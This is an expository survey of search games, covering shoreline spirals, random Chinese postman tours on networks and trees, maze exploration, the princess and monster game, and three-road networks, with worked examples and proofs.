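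A month later he proved the conjecture in *The logarithmic spiral is optimal for shoreline search* (2026). To keep a ratio of C, the swimmer must have met every shore at distance t/C by time t. Each point of her path covers the shores in a certain range of directions, and together these ranges must always cover the full circle. Temerev found a function of her current situation that limits the coverage she can sustain in the long run, and at the spiral's ratio that limit is exactly one full circle. A path with a lower ratio would need more than that at every moment, so no such path exists.

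Two independent programs checked the inequalities for this function on roughly a million small boxes, and the proof checker Lean verified several of the geometric steps. The rest of the proof is a conventional written argument. Temerev used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the approach and to search for the function.

The theorem covers only fixed paths, and a random choice among spirals might do better on average. *Spirals and Beyond* (2025) reports that three or more swimmers who start together should swim straight out in evenly spaced directions. A group of three then reaches any shore within twice its distance, and a group of n within 1/cos(π/n) times its distance. For two swimmers, the best known path is a double spiral with a ratio of 5.264, but the best lower bound listed in *Searching the Plane in the Segment Visibility Model* is 3.

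## Isaacs's question and Gal's solution for tours and trees, 1965 to 1979

On an unbounded line or plane, the searcher can only guarantee finding the hider within a time proportional to his distance. If he has to hide in a limited space, such as the streets of a town, she can guarantee finding him within a fixed time. Rufus Isaacs raised this problem in the last chapter of *Differential Games* (1965). Most of the book concerns pursuits in which the pursuer always knows where the evader is, but here the pursuer has to search for a hidden evader.

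### The simple search game

In what Isaacs called the simple search game, the hider picks a point in a region of total size μ. The searcher moves through the region at speed 1, and the payoff is the time until she reaches him. Isaacs assumed that she can find a tour that never covers the same ground twice. She tosses a coin and follows the tour either forwards or backwards. If she reaches a point at time t in one direction, she reaches it at time μ − t in the other, so wherever he hides, her average time is

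t/2 + (μ − t)/2 = μ/2.

On a 12 km ring road, for example, she reaches a hider 2 km away clockwise after either 2 km or 10 km, an average of 6 km.

The hider can guarantee the same average by hiding uniformly, so that each part of the region contains him with probability proportional to its size. By time t the searcher has covered at most t of the total μ, so he is still hidden with probability at least 1 − t/μ. The expected search time is the integral over time of the probability that he is still hidden, and this is at least

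∫ (1 − t/μ) dt = μ/2, with t running from 0 to μ.

The bounds agree, so the value is μ/2.

The hider's part of this proof holds against every possible search, but the searcher's part depends on the assumption about her tour. Suppose the region is a single road 1 km long and she has to start at one end. She can search it without covering any ground twice, but she cannot walk it in the opposite direction, because she would have to start at the other end. The hider goes to the far end and she needs the full kilometre, so the value is 1 instead of 1/2. If the road forks, she also has to walk back along one branch to search the other.

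### Gal's game on a network

Gal's *Search Games with Mobile and Immobile Hider* (1979) dropped the assumption and defined the game precisely. The search space is a connected network of total length μ, made up of a finite number of arcs with given lengths that meet at points called nodes. The hider picks a node or any point along an arc and stays there. The searcher knows the network and starts at a fixed node O, which the hider also knows. She moves at speed 1, can turn round anywhere, and notices him only when she reaches him. The payoff is the time she takes to find him.

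According to Gal's review in Alpern and colleagues, the game has a value even though both players have infinitely many pure strategies, and the searcher always has an optimal mixed strategy. The hider may not have one, but he can guarantee an average payoff as close to the value as he likes.

Uniform hiding still guarantees the hider μ/2, because that argument needed no assumption about the searcher's route, so the value V is at least μ/2. For the upper bound, Gal replaced Isaacs's perfect tour with the shortest walk that starts at O, covers every arc and returns to O. This is a Chinese postman tour, the shortest round for a postman who has to walk along every street, and its length is written μ̄. In a random Chinese postman tour, the searcher again tosses a coin for the direction. If she first reaches a point at time t in one direction, she reaches it at time μ̄ − t in the other, or possibly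 sooner if the tour passes that point more than once. Her average time to reach it is therefore at most μ̄/2, so V is at most μ̄/2.

The tour is never longer than 2μ. To see this, imagine a second copy of every arc beside the first. An even number of arcs now meets at every node, and a connected network with that property always has a closed walk that uses each arc exactly once. On the original network this walk covers every arc twice. Together the bounds are

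μ/2 ≤ V ≤ μ̄/2 ≤ μ.

So, in the worst case, the random tour takes at most twice as long as the best strategy. Lidbetter (2015), in *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour*, lowered this bound from 2 to 4/3. The tour is also practical. Jack Edmonds and Ellis Johnson published a method in 1973 that finds it in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of nodes, and the searcher then only has to flip a coin to choose which direction to follow it.

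### Where every arc needs walking only once

A network is Eulerian if an even number of arcs meets at every node. No arcs then need doubling, so the postman tour has length μ, the two bounds are equal, and V = μ/2, as in Isaacs's game.

Suppose two loops of road, one 4 km long and the other 6 km, meet at O. The total length is 10 km and the value is 5 km. The searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to walk round one loop and then the other, or to do the whole tour in reverse. She reaches a hider 1 km into the tour after either 1 km or 9 km, which averages 5 km. She must reverse the order of the loops as well as the direction round each. If she always did the short loop first and tossed a coin only for the direction round each loop, she would need 4 + 3 = 7 km on average to find a hider in the long loop.

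On a single ring, the hider can also play optimally by always choosing the point opposite O, which is μ/2 away in both directions. This is simpler than hiding uniformly. With two loops he has to randomize to get 5 km, since even the middle of the long loop is only 3 km from O.

Lidbetter states in his lecture that the value is greater than μ/2 on every network that is not Eulerian. Gal (2000), in *On the Optimality of a Simple Strategy for Searching Graphs*, identified a wider class of networks on which the bound μ̄/2 is exact.

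### Trees and dead ends

A tree is a network without loops, such as a river with its tributaries or a cave whose passages fork and never rejoin. A closed tour must follow every arc out and back, so μ̄ = 2μ, and the random tour finds the hider in an average time of at most μ. To match this bound, the hider needs a strategy that guarantees an average of at least μ, twice what the argument for uniform hiding gave.

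The hider should use only the dead ends. If he hides partway along an arc or at a fork, he can move outwards to a dead end beyond that point. Every path from O to the dead end passes his old hiding place, so the searcher never finds him sooner and usually takes longer.

How should he choose among the dead ends? Take the simplest case, several roads that start at O and have lengths a_1, a_2 and so on. Suppose he hides at the end of road i with probability a_i/μ. As in the box game without overlooking, where the hider chose boxes in proportion to their search times, the order of the searcher's visits then makes no difference. Whichever of two roads i and j she visits first, the trip there and back delays her by 2a_i a_j/μ on average, so her expected time is

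(Σ a_i² + 2 Σ a_i a_j)/μ = μ²/μ = μ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different roads.

On a tree with further forks, Gal's hider again chooses among the branches at each fork with probabilities proportional to their total lengths. A branch consists of an arc leading away from O at the fork and everything beyond it. The probability that he hides at a particular dead end is the product of the probabilities along the path from O. This is called the equal branch density distribution because all the branches at any fork have the same density, which is the probability that the hider is in a branch divided by the branch's length.

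### A worked tree

A small tree has four arcs with a total length of 9. An arc of length 3 leads from O to a dead end C, and an arc of length 1 leads from O to a fork D. From D, an arc of length 2 leads to a dead end A, and an arc of length 3 leads to a dead end B.

At O, the branch to C has length 3 and the branch through D has length 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the hider goes to C with probability 1/3 and towards D with probability 2/3. At D, the lengths are 2 and 3, so he continues to A with probability 2/5 and to B with probability 3/5. His probabilities are therefore 4/15 for A, 6/15 for B and 5/15 for C. (The tree comes from a survey chapter in Alpern and colleagues, which prints 2/15 and 3/15 for A and B. This is a misprint, since the three probabilities would then add up to only 2/3.)

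Against this hider, the searcher can visit the dead ends in six orders:

| Order | Time to A | Time to B | Time to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 16 | 9 | 10.2 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 4 | 11 | 9.8 |

The first four orders are depth-first searches, in which the searcher goes back from a fork towards O only after she has searched everything beyond the fork. All four take 9 on average, which is μ. The last two orders take longer because she leaves D with one of its branches unsearched and has to come back for it.

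The order C, B, A reverses the order A, B, C, and the two times for each dead end add up to 18. If she chooses between these orders by a coin toss, her average time to find the hider is 9 at any dead end and at most 9 anywhere else. The hider can guarantee an average of at least 9, so the value is 9.

The hider would do worse if he chose the three dead ends with equal probability, because searching them in the order A, B, C would then take only 26/3, or about 8.67, on average. Hiding uniformly along the whole tree would be much worse for him, because a depth-first search would then find him in about 7.17 on average.

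### Why every depth-first search takes μ

The general proof, which Lidbetter gives in his lecture, rests on a comparison of two consecutive stretches of a search. Suppose the searcher can do stretch X and then stretch Y, or the other way round. Let h(X) and h(Y) be the probabilities that she finds the hider there, and t(X) and t(Y) the times they take. If she moves X in front of Y, she finds a hider in X sooner by t(Y) and a hider in Y later by t(X). The gain is

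h(X) t(Y) − h(Y) t(X),

which is positive if h(X)/t(X) is greater than h(Y)/t(Y). She should therefore do the stretch with the higher probability per unit of time first, which is also how she chose between boxes. If the two ratios are equal, the order does not matter.

A depth-first search spends twice a branch's length inside it. Under Gal's distribution, the branches at a fork therefore all have the same probability per unit of time, so swapping two of them leaves the expected search time unchanged. Such swaps turn any depth-first search into any other, so all depth-first searches have the same expected search time. This time must be μ, because a search and its reverse reach each dead end at times that add up to 2μ.

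A search that is not depth-first leaves part of the tree unfinished and comes back to it later, as in the order A, C, B, which finds the hider in 10.2 units of time on average. When the searcher is back at D after visiting A, going to B and back takes 6 units and finds him with probability 6/15, or 1/15 per unit. Going to C and back to D takes 8 units and finds him with probability 5/15, or 1/24 per unit. She should therefore visit B before C, which lowers her average to 9.

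In other trees, the trip outside may be at least as good per unit of time as the unsearched branch at the fork. In that case the searcher would have gained by searching the outside part before entering. The trip outside includes two crossings of the arc that leads to the fork, and these find nothing. Searching the outside part first would have avoided these crossings, so its ratio would have been higher still. The part she searched first did need two such crossings, which lowers its ratio below that of the unsearched branch. The searcher can therefore improve any search that is not depth-first, and the hider's guarantee is exactly μ.

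This depends on how the hider chooses. In *Search and Delivery Man Problems*, Alpern and Lidbetter (2019) proved that a depth-first search is optimal for a searcher who knows the probabilities whenever the density of the part of the tree beyond a point never falls as the point moves away from O. Uniform hiding and Gal's distribution both meet this condition, so an interrupted search has no advantage against them. With other distributions, an interrupted search may be faster on average. In the worked tree, if the hider is at A with probability 50%, at C with 45% and at B with 5%, the order A, C, B takes 6.35 on average, compared with 6.55 for the best depth-first search.

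The value does not depend on the shape of the tree. It is 9 for nine kilometres of road, whether they form a single road or nine 1 km roads that start at O. The searcher has farther to go on the single road but knows where to look, while on the short roads she has to return to O after each failure. Moving O does not change the value either, although it changes the hiding probabilities. If the searcher started at D in the worked tree, the hider would choose A, B and C with probabilities 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, and the value would still be 9.

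### A maze without a map

Unlike the searchers discussed so far, someone looking for the exit of a maze does not know the network. In the version that Gal and Edward Anderson studied in 1990, as Alpern (2021) describes it in *The Faulty GPS Problem*, the searcher sees only the junction where she stands and the passages that leave it. She can leave marks at the junctions and choose among the passages at random.

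The first published method for solving mazes appeared in 1882, when Édouard Lucas described an algorithm by Trémaux. Gaston Tarry published another in 1895. Under Tarry's rule, the walker never takes a passage twice in the same direction, and she leaves a junction by the passage through which she first entered it only when no other way out remains. This rule takes her through every passage exactly once in each direction and back to the entrance, so she reaches the exit within 2μ.

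No fixed plan can guarantee appreciably less. Suppose many short passages of equal length lead from the entrance, and all but one are dead ends. Without a map she cannot tell them apart, and the exit may be in the passage her plan leaves until last.

Gal and Anderson showed that the average falls to μ if she follows the rule but chooses at random among the passages it allows. Reversing a tour explains this too. Walking it backwards swaps her first way into a junction with her last way out. Under Tarry's rule these are the same passage, so the reversed tour also obeys the rule. All tours are equally likely, because at a junction with k passages besides the one by which she first entered, each order of using those k has probability 1/k!, whatever she did elsewhere. She is therefore as likely to follow a tour as its reverse, and the two reach any point at times that add up to at most 2μ.

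No strategy can guarantee an average search time below μ for every maze, because the maze may be a tree, and on a tree even a searcher with a map cannot do better.

Gladkov and Pak (2024), in *Exploring mazes at random*, prove that a random depth-first search of a maze with two exit doors is equally likely to find either door first, even if one is close to the entrance and the other far away. For Tarry's rule, this follows from the reversal, since each door appears once in a complete tour and walking the tour backwards swaps their order.

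*Ariadne and Theseus* (2024) presents a method by which two explorers can cover any unknown network of m equally long passages in m steps, whereas a single explorer using depth-first search takes 2m. Claude Shannon's electromechanical mouse used depth-first search to find its way through a small maze in 1952.

### A hider in a field

A path has no width, so a searcher in a two-dimensional region would never finish if she had to reach the hider's exact point. Gal therefore gave her a discovery radius r, small compared with the region, and she finds the hider as soon as she is within r of him. She clears a strip of width 2r as she walks, so a closed path that covers the whole region has a length of about area/(2r). As on an Eulerian network, she follows this path in a random direction, and she finds him after walking an average distance of about area/(4r).

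The hider again hides uniformly. The searcher covers at most 2r of new area per unit of time, so by time t she has found him with probability at most about 2rt/area. The same integral as in Isaacs's game gives an average search time of about area/(4r), which is therefore approximately the value.

In a square field with sides of 1 km, a searcher who can see 10 m in every direction covers a strip 20 m wide. Her path is about 50 km long, and she needs 25 km on average to find the hider. The result is approximate because neighbouring strips have to overlap a little. If she walks up and down the field in long rows and returns along one edge, strips without overlap would miss small corners at the bends, about 0.2% of this field. This loss becomes negligible as the detection radius r shrinks.

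Doubling the discovery radius halves the search time. Gal also proved in 1979 that the search takes twice as long if the hider can move, at least in a convex region.

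## The hider who moves: the princess and monster game, 1965 to 2026

The hider in Gal's field does not move, so ground the searcher has covered stays clear. Isaacs also asked what happens if the hider can move into ground already searched. In his 1965 book, a monster looks for a princess in a totally dark room of any shape. Both know where the walls are, but neither learns anything about the other's movements before they meet. The monster moves at a known speed, taken as 1, and catches the princess as soon as she is within a distance r, which is small compared with the room. She may move as she likes, and the payoff is the time until capture.

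Isaacs thought that how the players randomize would hardly matter. Geupel (2011), in *The 'Princess and Monster' Game on an Interval*, quotes his view that "probably any haphazard meandering will do about as well as any other". Gal's solution of the game in a room later showed that this is not quite right.

### A ring

As a first step, Isaacs suggested the same game on a circle. Mikhail Zelikin solved it in 1972, and Steve Alpern solved it independently in work published in 1974. The game is played in a ring-shaped corridor of length μ. Both players can start anywhere and move at speeds up to 1, and the monster has to reach the exact point where the princess is.

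The monster starts at a random point on the ring and tosses a coin to decide whether to run halfway round clockwise or anticlockwise. It then tosses the coin again for the next half tour, and so on. Two monsters that started together and ran in opposite directions would close in on the opposite point with the princess between them, so at least one would meet her. Each half tour therefore catches her with probability at least 1/2, however she moves.

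She cannot delay the capture within a half tour either. If she runs clockwise at speed v, a monster that runs clockwise closes in on her at speed 1 − v and one that runs anticlockwise at speed 1 + v, which average 1 for every v. Because the monster's starting point is random, the probability that it has caught her grows at a constant rate of 1/μ and reaches exactly 1/2 after a half tour. If it fails, it is still equally likely, to her, to be anywhere, because for almost every starting point exactly one of the two directions would have caught her. The next half tour is therefore like the first.

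On average the monster needs one failed half tour, which takes μ/2, and then catches her halfway through the successful one, after a further μ/4. The expected capture time is therefore

μ/2 + μ/4 = 3μ/4.

The princess can use the same strategy. Because a meeting is symmetric, the argument also works with the roles exchanged, so she can guarantee at least 3μ/4 against any monster, which is the value of the game. On a 12 km ring, the monster travels 9 km on average to catch her, compared with 6 km for a hider who stays put.

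### How the princess hides in a room

Gal solved the game in a room in 1979. If the room has area A, the value is approximately A/(2r), twice the value for a stationary hider.

His princess goes to a random point, stays there for a while, goes to another random point, and repeats this until the monster catches her. Suppose each stay lasts a time T. The monster clears at most 2rT of new area during a stay, so it finds her with probability at most p = 2rT/A. Once she has moved, the ground it has cleared is worthless, because she is again equally likely to be anywhere. If we ignore the time she spends moving, the expected capture time is at least

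T/p − T/2 = A/(2r) − T/2.

The factor of two comes from these fresh starts. Against a stationary hider, the monster's chance of success per minute rises as the unsearched area shrinks, and the search ends by time A/(2r). Against the moving princess, that chance stays the same, and at time A/(2r) she is still free with a probability of about 37%.

The princess must not stay too long in one place, because stays of length T shorten the average search by T/2. In the square field from the stationary game, with sides of 1 km and r = 10 m, A/(2r) is 50 km. If she moves each time the monster has walked 7 km, it finds her during a given stay with probability 0.14 and walks about 46.5 km on average before catching her. If she moved only every 50 km, it could search the whole field during one stay, and the average would fall to 25 km.

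She must not move too often either, since she may run into the monster on the way. A walk between two random points in the field is about 0.5 km long. That is a small part of each 7 km, but walking would take up most of her time if she moved every few hundred metres. Each stay should therefore be much longer than the time she needs to cross the room and much shorter than A/(2r). When r is small, a wide range of lengths meets both conditions.

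The monster finds the princess sooner if she keeps moving. If both players moved at speed 1 in independent random directions, their average relative speed would be 4/π, or about 1.27, and the monster would find her in about 79% of the time it needs when she mostly stays still.

Robbert Fokkink, Geupel and Kensaku Kikuta, in a chapter of Alpern and colleagues' book, think it plausible that the monster gains nothing from hearing when the princess moves. If her stays have a fixed length, the monster already knows when she moves, and only where she goes is secret.

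### How the monster searches

Gal's monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles. It picks one at random, searches it in a random way for some time, and then goes on to another random one. Because the princess moves, the monster cannot simply walk one tour of the whole room, as it would for a stationary hider.

To see how this works in the square field, we can divide it into 50 lanes, each 20 m wide and 1 km long. The monster picks a lane at random and runs its full length down the middle. However the princess moves, the monster is level with her at some moment during the run, since it starts behind or level with her and finishes ahead or level. If she is in its lane at that moment, she is at most 10 m away and the monster catches her. This has probability 1/50 whatever she does, provided that the runs start at fixed times, so that the moment does not depend on which lane the monster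 picked. With a new random lane for each run, the monster needs 50 runs on average, or 50 km, which is A/(2r).

This leaves out the time spent changing lanes. Two random lanes are on average 333 m apart, which would add a third to the length of the search. The monster therefore stays within a narrow rectangle of neighbouring lanes for several runs. With five lanes to a rectangle, a change is only 32 m long on average.

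But it must not stay too long. If the princess is elsewhere, all its runs in the rectangle are useless, and if she is there, it may draw lanes it has already tried. It should make enough runs that the walk to the next rectangle is short by comparison, but leave after searching only a small part of the rectangle. Fifty lanes are too few to do both well. As r shrinks, the number of lanes grows, and the losses from walking and from staying too long can both be made as small as we like.

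The result is asymptotic. The ratio of the value to A/(2r) approaches 1 as r approaches 0, but at any given r the value may differ from A/(2r). The princess's speed does not matter in the limit, because the argument for the monster's strategy holds whatever her speed, and even a slow princess can spend almost all her time standing still if r is small enough.

Gal proved the result for convex rooms, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside. According to his review in Alpern and colleagues, the proof in his 1980 book requires only a much weaker condition. The strategy can also be adapted to more than two dimensions, a varying capture radius and several searchers.

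### A princess who sometimes learns where the monster is

Gal's monster relies on the princess not knowing which rectangle it is in. If she knew, she could go somewhere else and wait safely until it left.

In 1988 Steven Lalley and Herbert Robbins proposed a search without this weakness. The monster walks in a straight line until it hits a wall, then turns in a random direction back into the room and walks straight to the next wall. The princess gains little from occasionally learning the monster's position, because it is a poor guide to where the monster will be several crossings later.

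In the version that *A Stochastic Search Algorithm with an Application to Multidimensional Integration* (Borovkov, 1992) extends to higher dimensions, the monster leaves the wall in a random direction. The density of θ, its angle from the perpendicular, is proportional to cos θ, so half of its departures are within 30 degrees of the perpendicular. In the long run it spends equal time in equal areas, and the points where it hits the walls are spread evenly along them. If all directions were equally likely, it would walk close to the wall too often. In a round room, for instance, it would spend too much time near the edge and too little in the middle.

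Gal's review calls this search ineffective in rooms that are not convex. For example, if a narrow door connects two chambers, the monster rarely walks through it and can spend a very long time in the wrong chamber. Gal's strategy also works in non-convex rooms, so each strategy has an advantage the other lacks.

Borovkov used the walk to estimate integrals over high-dimensional regions, which works because the average of a function along the monster's path approaches its average over the region. In a test on a 20-dimensional ball, his method took thousands of times less computer time than drawing random points from a surrounding cube and discarding those that missed the ball.

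### A corridor with two ends

The game is harder on a straight corridor than on a ring. The corridor runs from −1 to 1. Both players again choose where to start, and the monster has to reach the princess's exact point.

The monster's obvious search is to start at a random end and run to the other. The princess's best reply is to wait in the middle until just before time 1 and then run to a random end. If the monster comes from that end, it meets her at time 1. Otherwise it follows her and catches her at the end at time 2, so the average capture time is 3/2.

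For a long time nobody seems to have studied this game, because 3/2 looked like the obvious value. Alpern, Fokkink, Roy Lindelauf and Geert Jan Olsder proved in *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval* (2008) that the value is lower, between 15/11 and 13/9.

Geupel's thesis works through a simple improvement. With probability 7/8, the monster sweeps the corridor from a random end as before. With probability 1/8, it starts in the middle and runs towards a random end. Halfway to that end, it turns, runs to the far end and then comes back along the whole corridor. It turns where it would meet a sweep from the end it was running towards, and then follows that sweep's path to the far end.

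Suppose the princess is within 1/2 of the middle at time 1/2. A monster that started in the middle has then already caught her if it ran in the right direction, which has probability 1/16. One of the two sweeps catches her by time 1, with probability 7/16, and all the remaining possibilities catch her by time 2. The average is at most

1/16 × 1/2 + 7/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 2 = 47/32,

or about 1.469. If she is farther out at time 1/2, one of the sweeps has already caught her. A monster that started in the middle and ran towards her turns back before it reaches her and may take until time 4, but the average again comes to at most 47/32.

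For the bound of 13/9, the monster sweeps with probability 7/9. With probability 2/9, it starts at a random point instead of the middle, runs in a random direction until it would meet the sweep from that end, and then joins that sweep.

The princess also gains by starting at a random point. She waits there until a sweep from the nearer end would be about to reach her, runs ahead of it towards the middle, turns just before reaching it and runs back to that end. Against a sweep this does as well as waiting in the middle, without the risk of immediate capture by a monster that starts there. She uses this strategy with probability 8/11 and stays at a random end with probability 3/11, which guarantees 15/11.

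| Player | Strategy | Average capture time |
|---|---|---|
| Monster | Sweep from a random end | at most 1.5 |
| Monster | Sweep (7/8) or start in the middle (1/8) | at most 1.469 |
| Monster | Sweep (7/9) or start at a random point (2/9) | at most 1.444 |
| Princess | Stay at a random end | at least 1 |
| Princess | Stay at a random end (3/11) or start at a random point (8/11) | at least 1.364 |
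| Princess | The same, with probabilities from a computer | at least 1.373 |

Some general properties of good strategies narrow the search for a solution. A monster that reaches an end should run straight to the other, and a princess who reaches an end should stay there. She never needs to run faster than the monster or cross the middle. To see why she can stay on one side, suppose two of her equally likely paths cross. She can exchange their continuations at the crossing, so one path always stays to the left of the other. At every moment the two paths occupy the same points as before, so the monster reaches the first of them no sooner, and then the other no sooner either. She can use every path and its mirror image equally often, and any path that crosses the middle meets its mirror image there, so exchanging their continuations keeps each on its own side.

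Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues (2006), in *Numerical Approaches to the 'Princess and Monster' Game on the Interval*, allowed the princess only the two kinds of path in the last rows of the table and calculated the best probabilities on a grid of points. The monster's best replies to these paths are of a few known kinds, so the value of this restricted game is also a lower bound for the full game. They found a value of about 1.373 and guessed that it was exactly 11/8, or 1.375. Geupel repeated the calculation with much finer grids. The values rose but levelled off near 1.373, which rules out 11/8 for the restricted game.

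In Geupel's solution, the princess stays at each end with probability 0.127, starts right beside the middle with probability 0.236, and otherwise starts at a random point elsewhere. The monster sweeps with probability 0.814. Its most common alternative is to start just inside one end, run to the other end and come back. A princess inside the corridor waits until a sweep is just about to reach her, so a monster with this tiny head start catches her before she runs. The drawback is that it doesn't catch a princess at the nearby end until the very last moment.

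The full game has value 1.373 if the princess can do no better with other paths, which is conjectured but not proved. The best proven upper bound is still 13/9, or about 1.444. Geupel calculated that a monster that either sweeps or joins a sweep cannot guarantee less than about 1.42, however it chooses where to start, so a better choice of random starting point could lower the bound only slightly.

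The exact value still seems to be unknown in 2026, and the ring remains the only network with an exact solution. For networks without loops, Fokkink, Geupel and Kikuta conjecture that the princess has an optimal strategy in which any two of her possible paths stay together once they have met. The paths on the corridor have this property.

### A hider who sees part of the route

The princess moves without knowing where the monster has been. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026), the hider gets some of this information but can move only once. He hides a treasure in one of N locations, and the searcher visits them one after another from a fixed starting point. The payoff is the distance she travels before she finds it. After a set number of visits, he sees which locations she has visited and in what order. If she has not found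 the treasure, he may move it to another unvisited location, with a penalty c subtracted from his payoff.

Surve and colleagues compare a searcher who chooses her route as if the treasure could not move, and then keeps to it, with one who knows that the hider may move it and plans for this.

For example, suppose there are three locations, all at distance 1 from the start and from one another. If the treasure stays put, the searcher can play optimally by tossing a coin to choose between the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and the value is 2. But if the hider can move the treasure and knows that she uses only these two routes, he can infer the rest of her route from her first visit. If she visits location 1 first and the treasure is in location 2, he moves it to location 3 and gains 1 − c. The treasure is in location 2 with probability 1/3, so his average payoff rises to 2 + (1 − c)/3 when c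 is less than 1.

A searcher who expects this can choose among all six orders with equal probability. After the first visit, the other two locations are equally likely to come next, so the hider gains nothing by moving the treasure and the value is again 2. Tossing a coin to choose between a tour and its reverse, which is optimal against a stationary hider on a ring or a tree, is therefore a poor choice if the hider can watch the start of the tour and then move.

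Surve and colleagues prove upper bounds on what the hider gains from his glimpse of the route, in terms of the cost of moving. He gains nothing if the original game has a single solution in which neither side randomizes. This happens, for example, when all the locations lie in one direction along a road, because he then hides at the far end and already knows her route. Surve and colleagues also show that a searcher who anticipates the move lowers the hider's payoff, and they bound the reduction by comparing the payoff tables of the two versions entry by entry. In their numerical examples, the glimpse is worth less to him when it comes later in the search and when moving costs more.

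## Networks beyond trees, and other ways of searching them, 1979 to 2025

On trees and Eulerian networks, the random Chinese postman tour is optimal against a hider who does not move. Most road networks are neither trees nor Eulerian, and the search game on one of the smallest networks of this kind took about fifteen years to solve.

### Three roads between two points

Three roads, each 1 km long, join two points O and Z, and the searcher starts at O. The total length μ is 3 km. She has to walk one road twice to return to O, so the postman tour has length μ̄ = 4 km. If the hider chooses his position uniformly at random, she walks at least 1.5 km on average before finding him. She can keep that average to at most 2 km by walking the postman tour in a random direction, so the value of the game lies between 1.5 and 2 km.

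The searcher can improve on 2 by taking the roads in random order. She walks to Z by the first road, back to O by the second and to Z again by the third. If the hider is at distance x from Z, she finds him after 1 − x, 1 + x or 3 − x, depending on whether he is on the first, second or third road. These times are equally likely, so the average is (5 − x)/3, which is at most 5/3.

The hider's best reply is to stay right beside Z. But a searcher who expected this would walk to Z, look a few steps into each of the other two roads and find him after about 1 km. In the late 1970s Donald Newman, Beck's co-author on the search of a line, proposed a strategy that sometimes includes such a look. After reaching Z, the searcher goes a distance y along a second road and returns to Z. She then takes the third road to O and walks the second road from that end. The distance y is 0 with probability 3/4, and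 the remaining probability is spread between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69) with density e^y/4.

Her search time depends on the hider's road as follows:

| Hider's road | Time to find him at distance x from Z |
|---|---|
| First | 1 − x |
| Second, if x is at most y | 1 + x |
| Second, if x is greater than y | 3 + 2y − x |
| Third | 1 + 2y + x |

The average time over y and the three roads is (4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.564, for every x up to ln 2. It is lower farther from Z.

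The hider can guarantee the same average by picking a road at random and hiding on it at a distance x from Z between 0 and ln 2, with density 2e^(−x). Suppose the searcher has gone a distance y along the second road and considers going a further short distance h. If the hider is in that stretch, she finds him 2 km sooner than she would by coming back for him at the end. If he is farther along the second road or on the third, she finds him 2h later. The expected gain and loss are equal when the density at y equals 1 plus the probability that x is greater than y. The density 2e^(−x) satisfies this at every point, so she gains nothing by choosing one turning point over another.

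Finding these strategies was easier than proving that no others do better. *Search Games*, Gal's 1980 book, contained a proof under restrictions. F. A. Bostock then solved a discrete version of the game in *On a Discrete Search Problem on Three Arcs* (1984) and obtained the continuous solution as a limit. The full proof came from Pavlović (1993), in *Search Game on an Odd Number of Arcs with Immobile Hider*, who solved the game for any odd number of equal arcs between two points. (With an even number the network is Eulerian and the value is μ/2.)

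### Where the random tour is optimal

Gal's two solved classes are special cases of a larger one, the weakly Eulerian networks. An arc is a bridge if removing it would cut the network in two. Removing all the bridges leaves connected pieces called blocks, some of which may be single points. A network is weakly Eulerian if, in every block, an even number of the remaining arcs meet at each node. Such a network looks like a tree in which Eulerian networks have replaced some of the points.

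J. H. Reijnierse and J. A. M. Potters proved in 1993 that the random postman tour is optimal if the blocks are points or single loops, and Reijnierse extended this to all weakly Eulerian networks in his 1995 thesis. Gal's *On the optimality of a simple strategy for searching graphs* gave a simpler proof and added the converse, so the value is μ̄/2 if and only if the network is weakly Eulerian.

In his lecture, Lidbetter proves the "if" half with two observations about changes to a network:

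- Gluing two points together cannot raise the value, because the searcher can still follow every route she had before.
- Removing an arc cannot raise the value if the rest of the network joins its two ends by a route that is no longer. A hider who never uses the arc loses nothing when the searcher gets it back, since it offers her no shortcut.

Now we glue all the nodes of each block into one point, so that every arc of the block becomes a loop. The midpoint of a loop divides it into two arcs of equal length, and we can remove one of them. This leaves a tree in which a dead end of half the length replaces each loop. The tree's value is its total length, which is the length of the bridges plus half the length of the blocks. On the original network the postman tour crosses every bridge twice and every other arc once, so the tree's value is μ̄/2. The original network's value is at least the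 tree's and at most μ̄/2, so it equals μ̄/2.

The argument also gives a strategy for the hider. Suppose a 1 km dead end leaves a 2 km ring road at the point opposite O. Gluing that point to O turns the ring into two loops of 1 km, so the tree has arms of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 km. Under Gal's rule for trees, the hider chooses the end of the dead end with probability 1/2 and the middle of each half of the ring with probability 1/4. A searcher who walks half the ring, searches the dead end and then finishes the ring reaches these three places after 0.5, 2 and 3.5 km. The expected distance is 2 km, half the length of the postman tour.

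### Everywhere else

On any other network, the searcher can do better than the random tour. One way to do so comes from Alpern (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek Games on a Network, Using Combinatorial Search Paths*. His searcher can turn round only at junctions, like a large vehicle looking for roadside bombs. If three roads of lengths a, b and c join O and Z, and a is the shortest, the value of this game is

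(μ² + a²)/(2μ).

With probability (μ + a)/(2μ), where μ is the total length of the roads and a is the length of the shortest, the searcher takes the shortest road to Z and then goes round the loop formed by the other two in a random direction. Otherwise she goes round the loop from O first and searches the shortest road last. With roads of 1, 2 and 3 km the value is 37/12, about 3.08, whereas the random tour guarantees 3.5. With three roads of 1 km each the value is 5/3, about 0.1 km more than the average search time when she can turn back partway along a road.

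Alpern also refuted Gal's 2005 conjecture that an optimal searcher never needs to walk any part of a network more than twice. In his example, a very short road connects O to each of two copies of the three-road network. A searcher who may use each connecting road only twice has to finish one copy before she enters the other. The hider picks a copy at random and plays his three-road strategy there. Half the time she begins with the wrong copy and must walk 4 km to tour it, so she needs at least 1.564 + 2 = 3.564 km on average.

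The searcher does better by searching two roads on one side, then all of the other side, then returning for the last road on the first side. If she chooses the sides and roads at random, she finds a hider at the far end of one of the six roads after 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 or 7 km, an average of 3.33 km, and she finds a hider nearer to O no later on average. She crosses one of the connecting roads three times on this route. Alpern left open whether three crossings are always enough.

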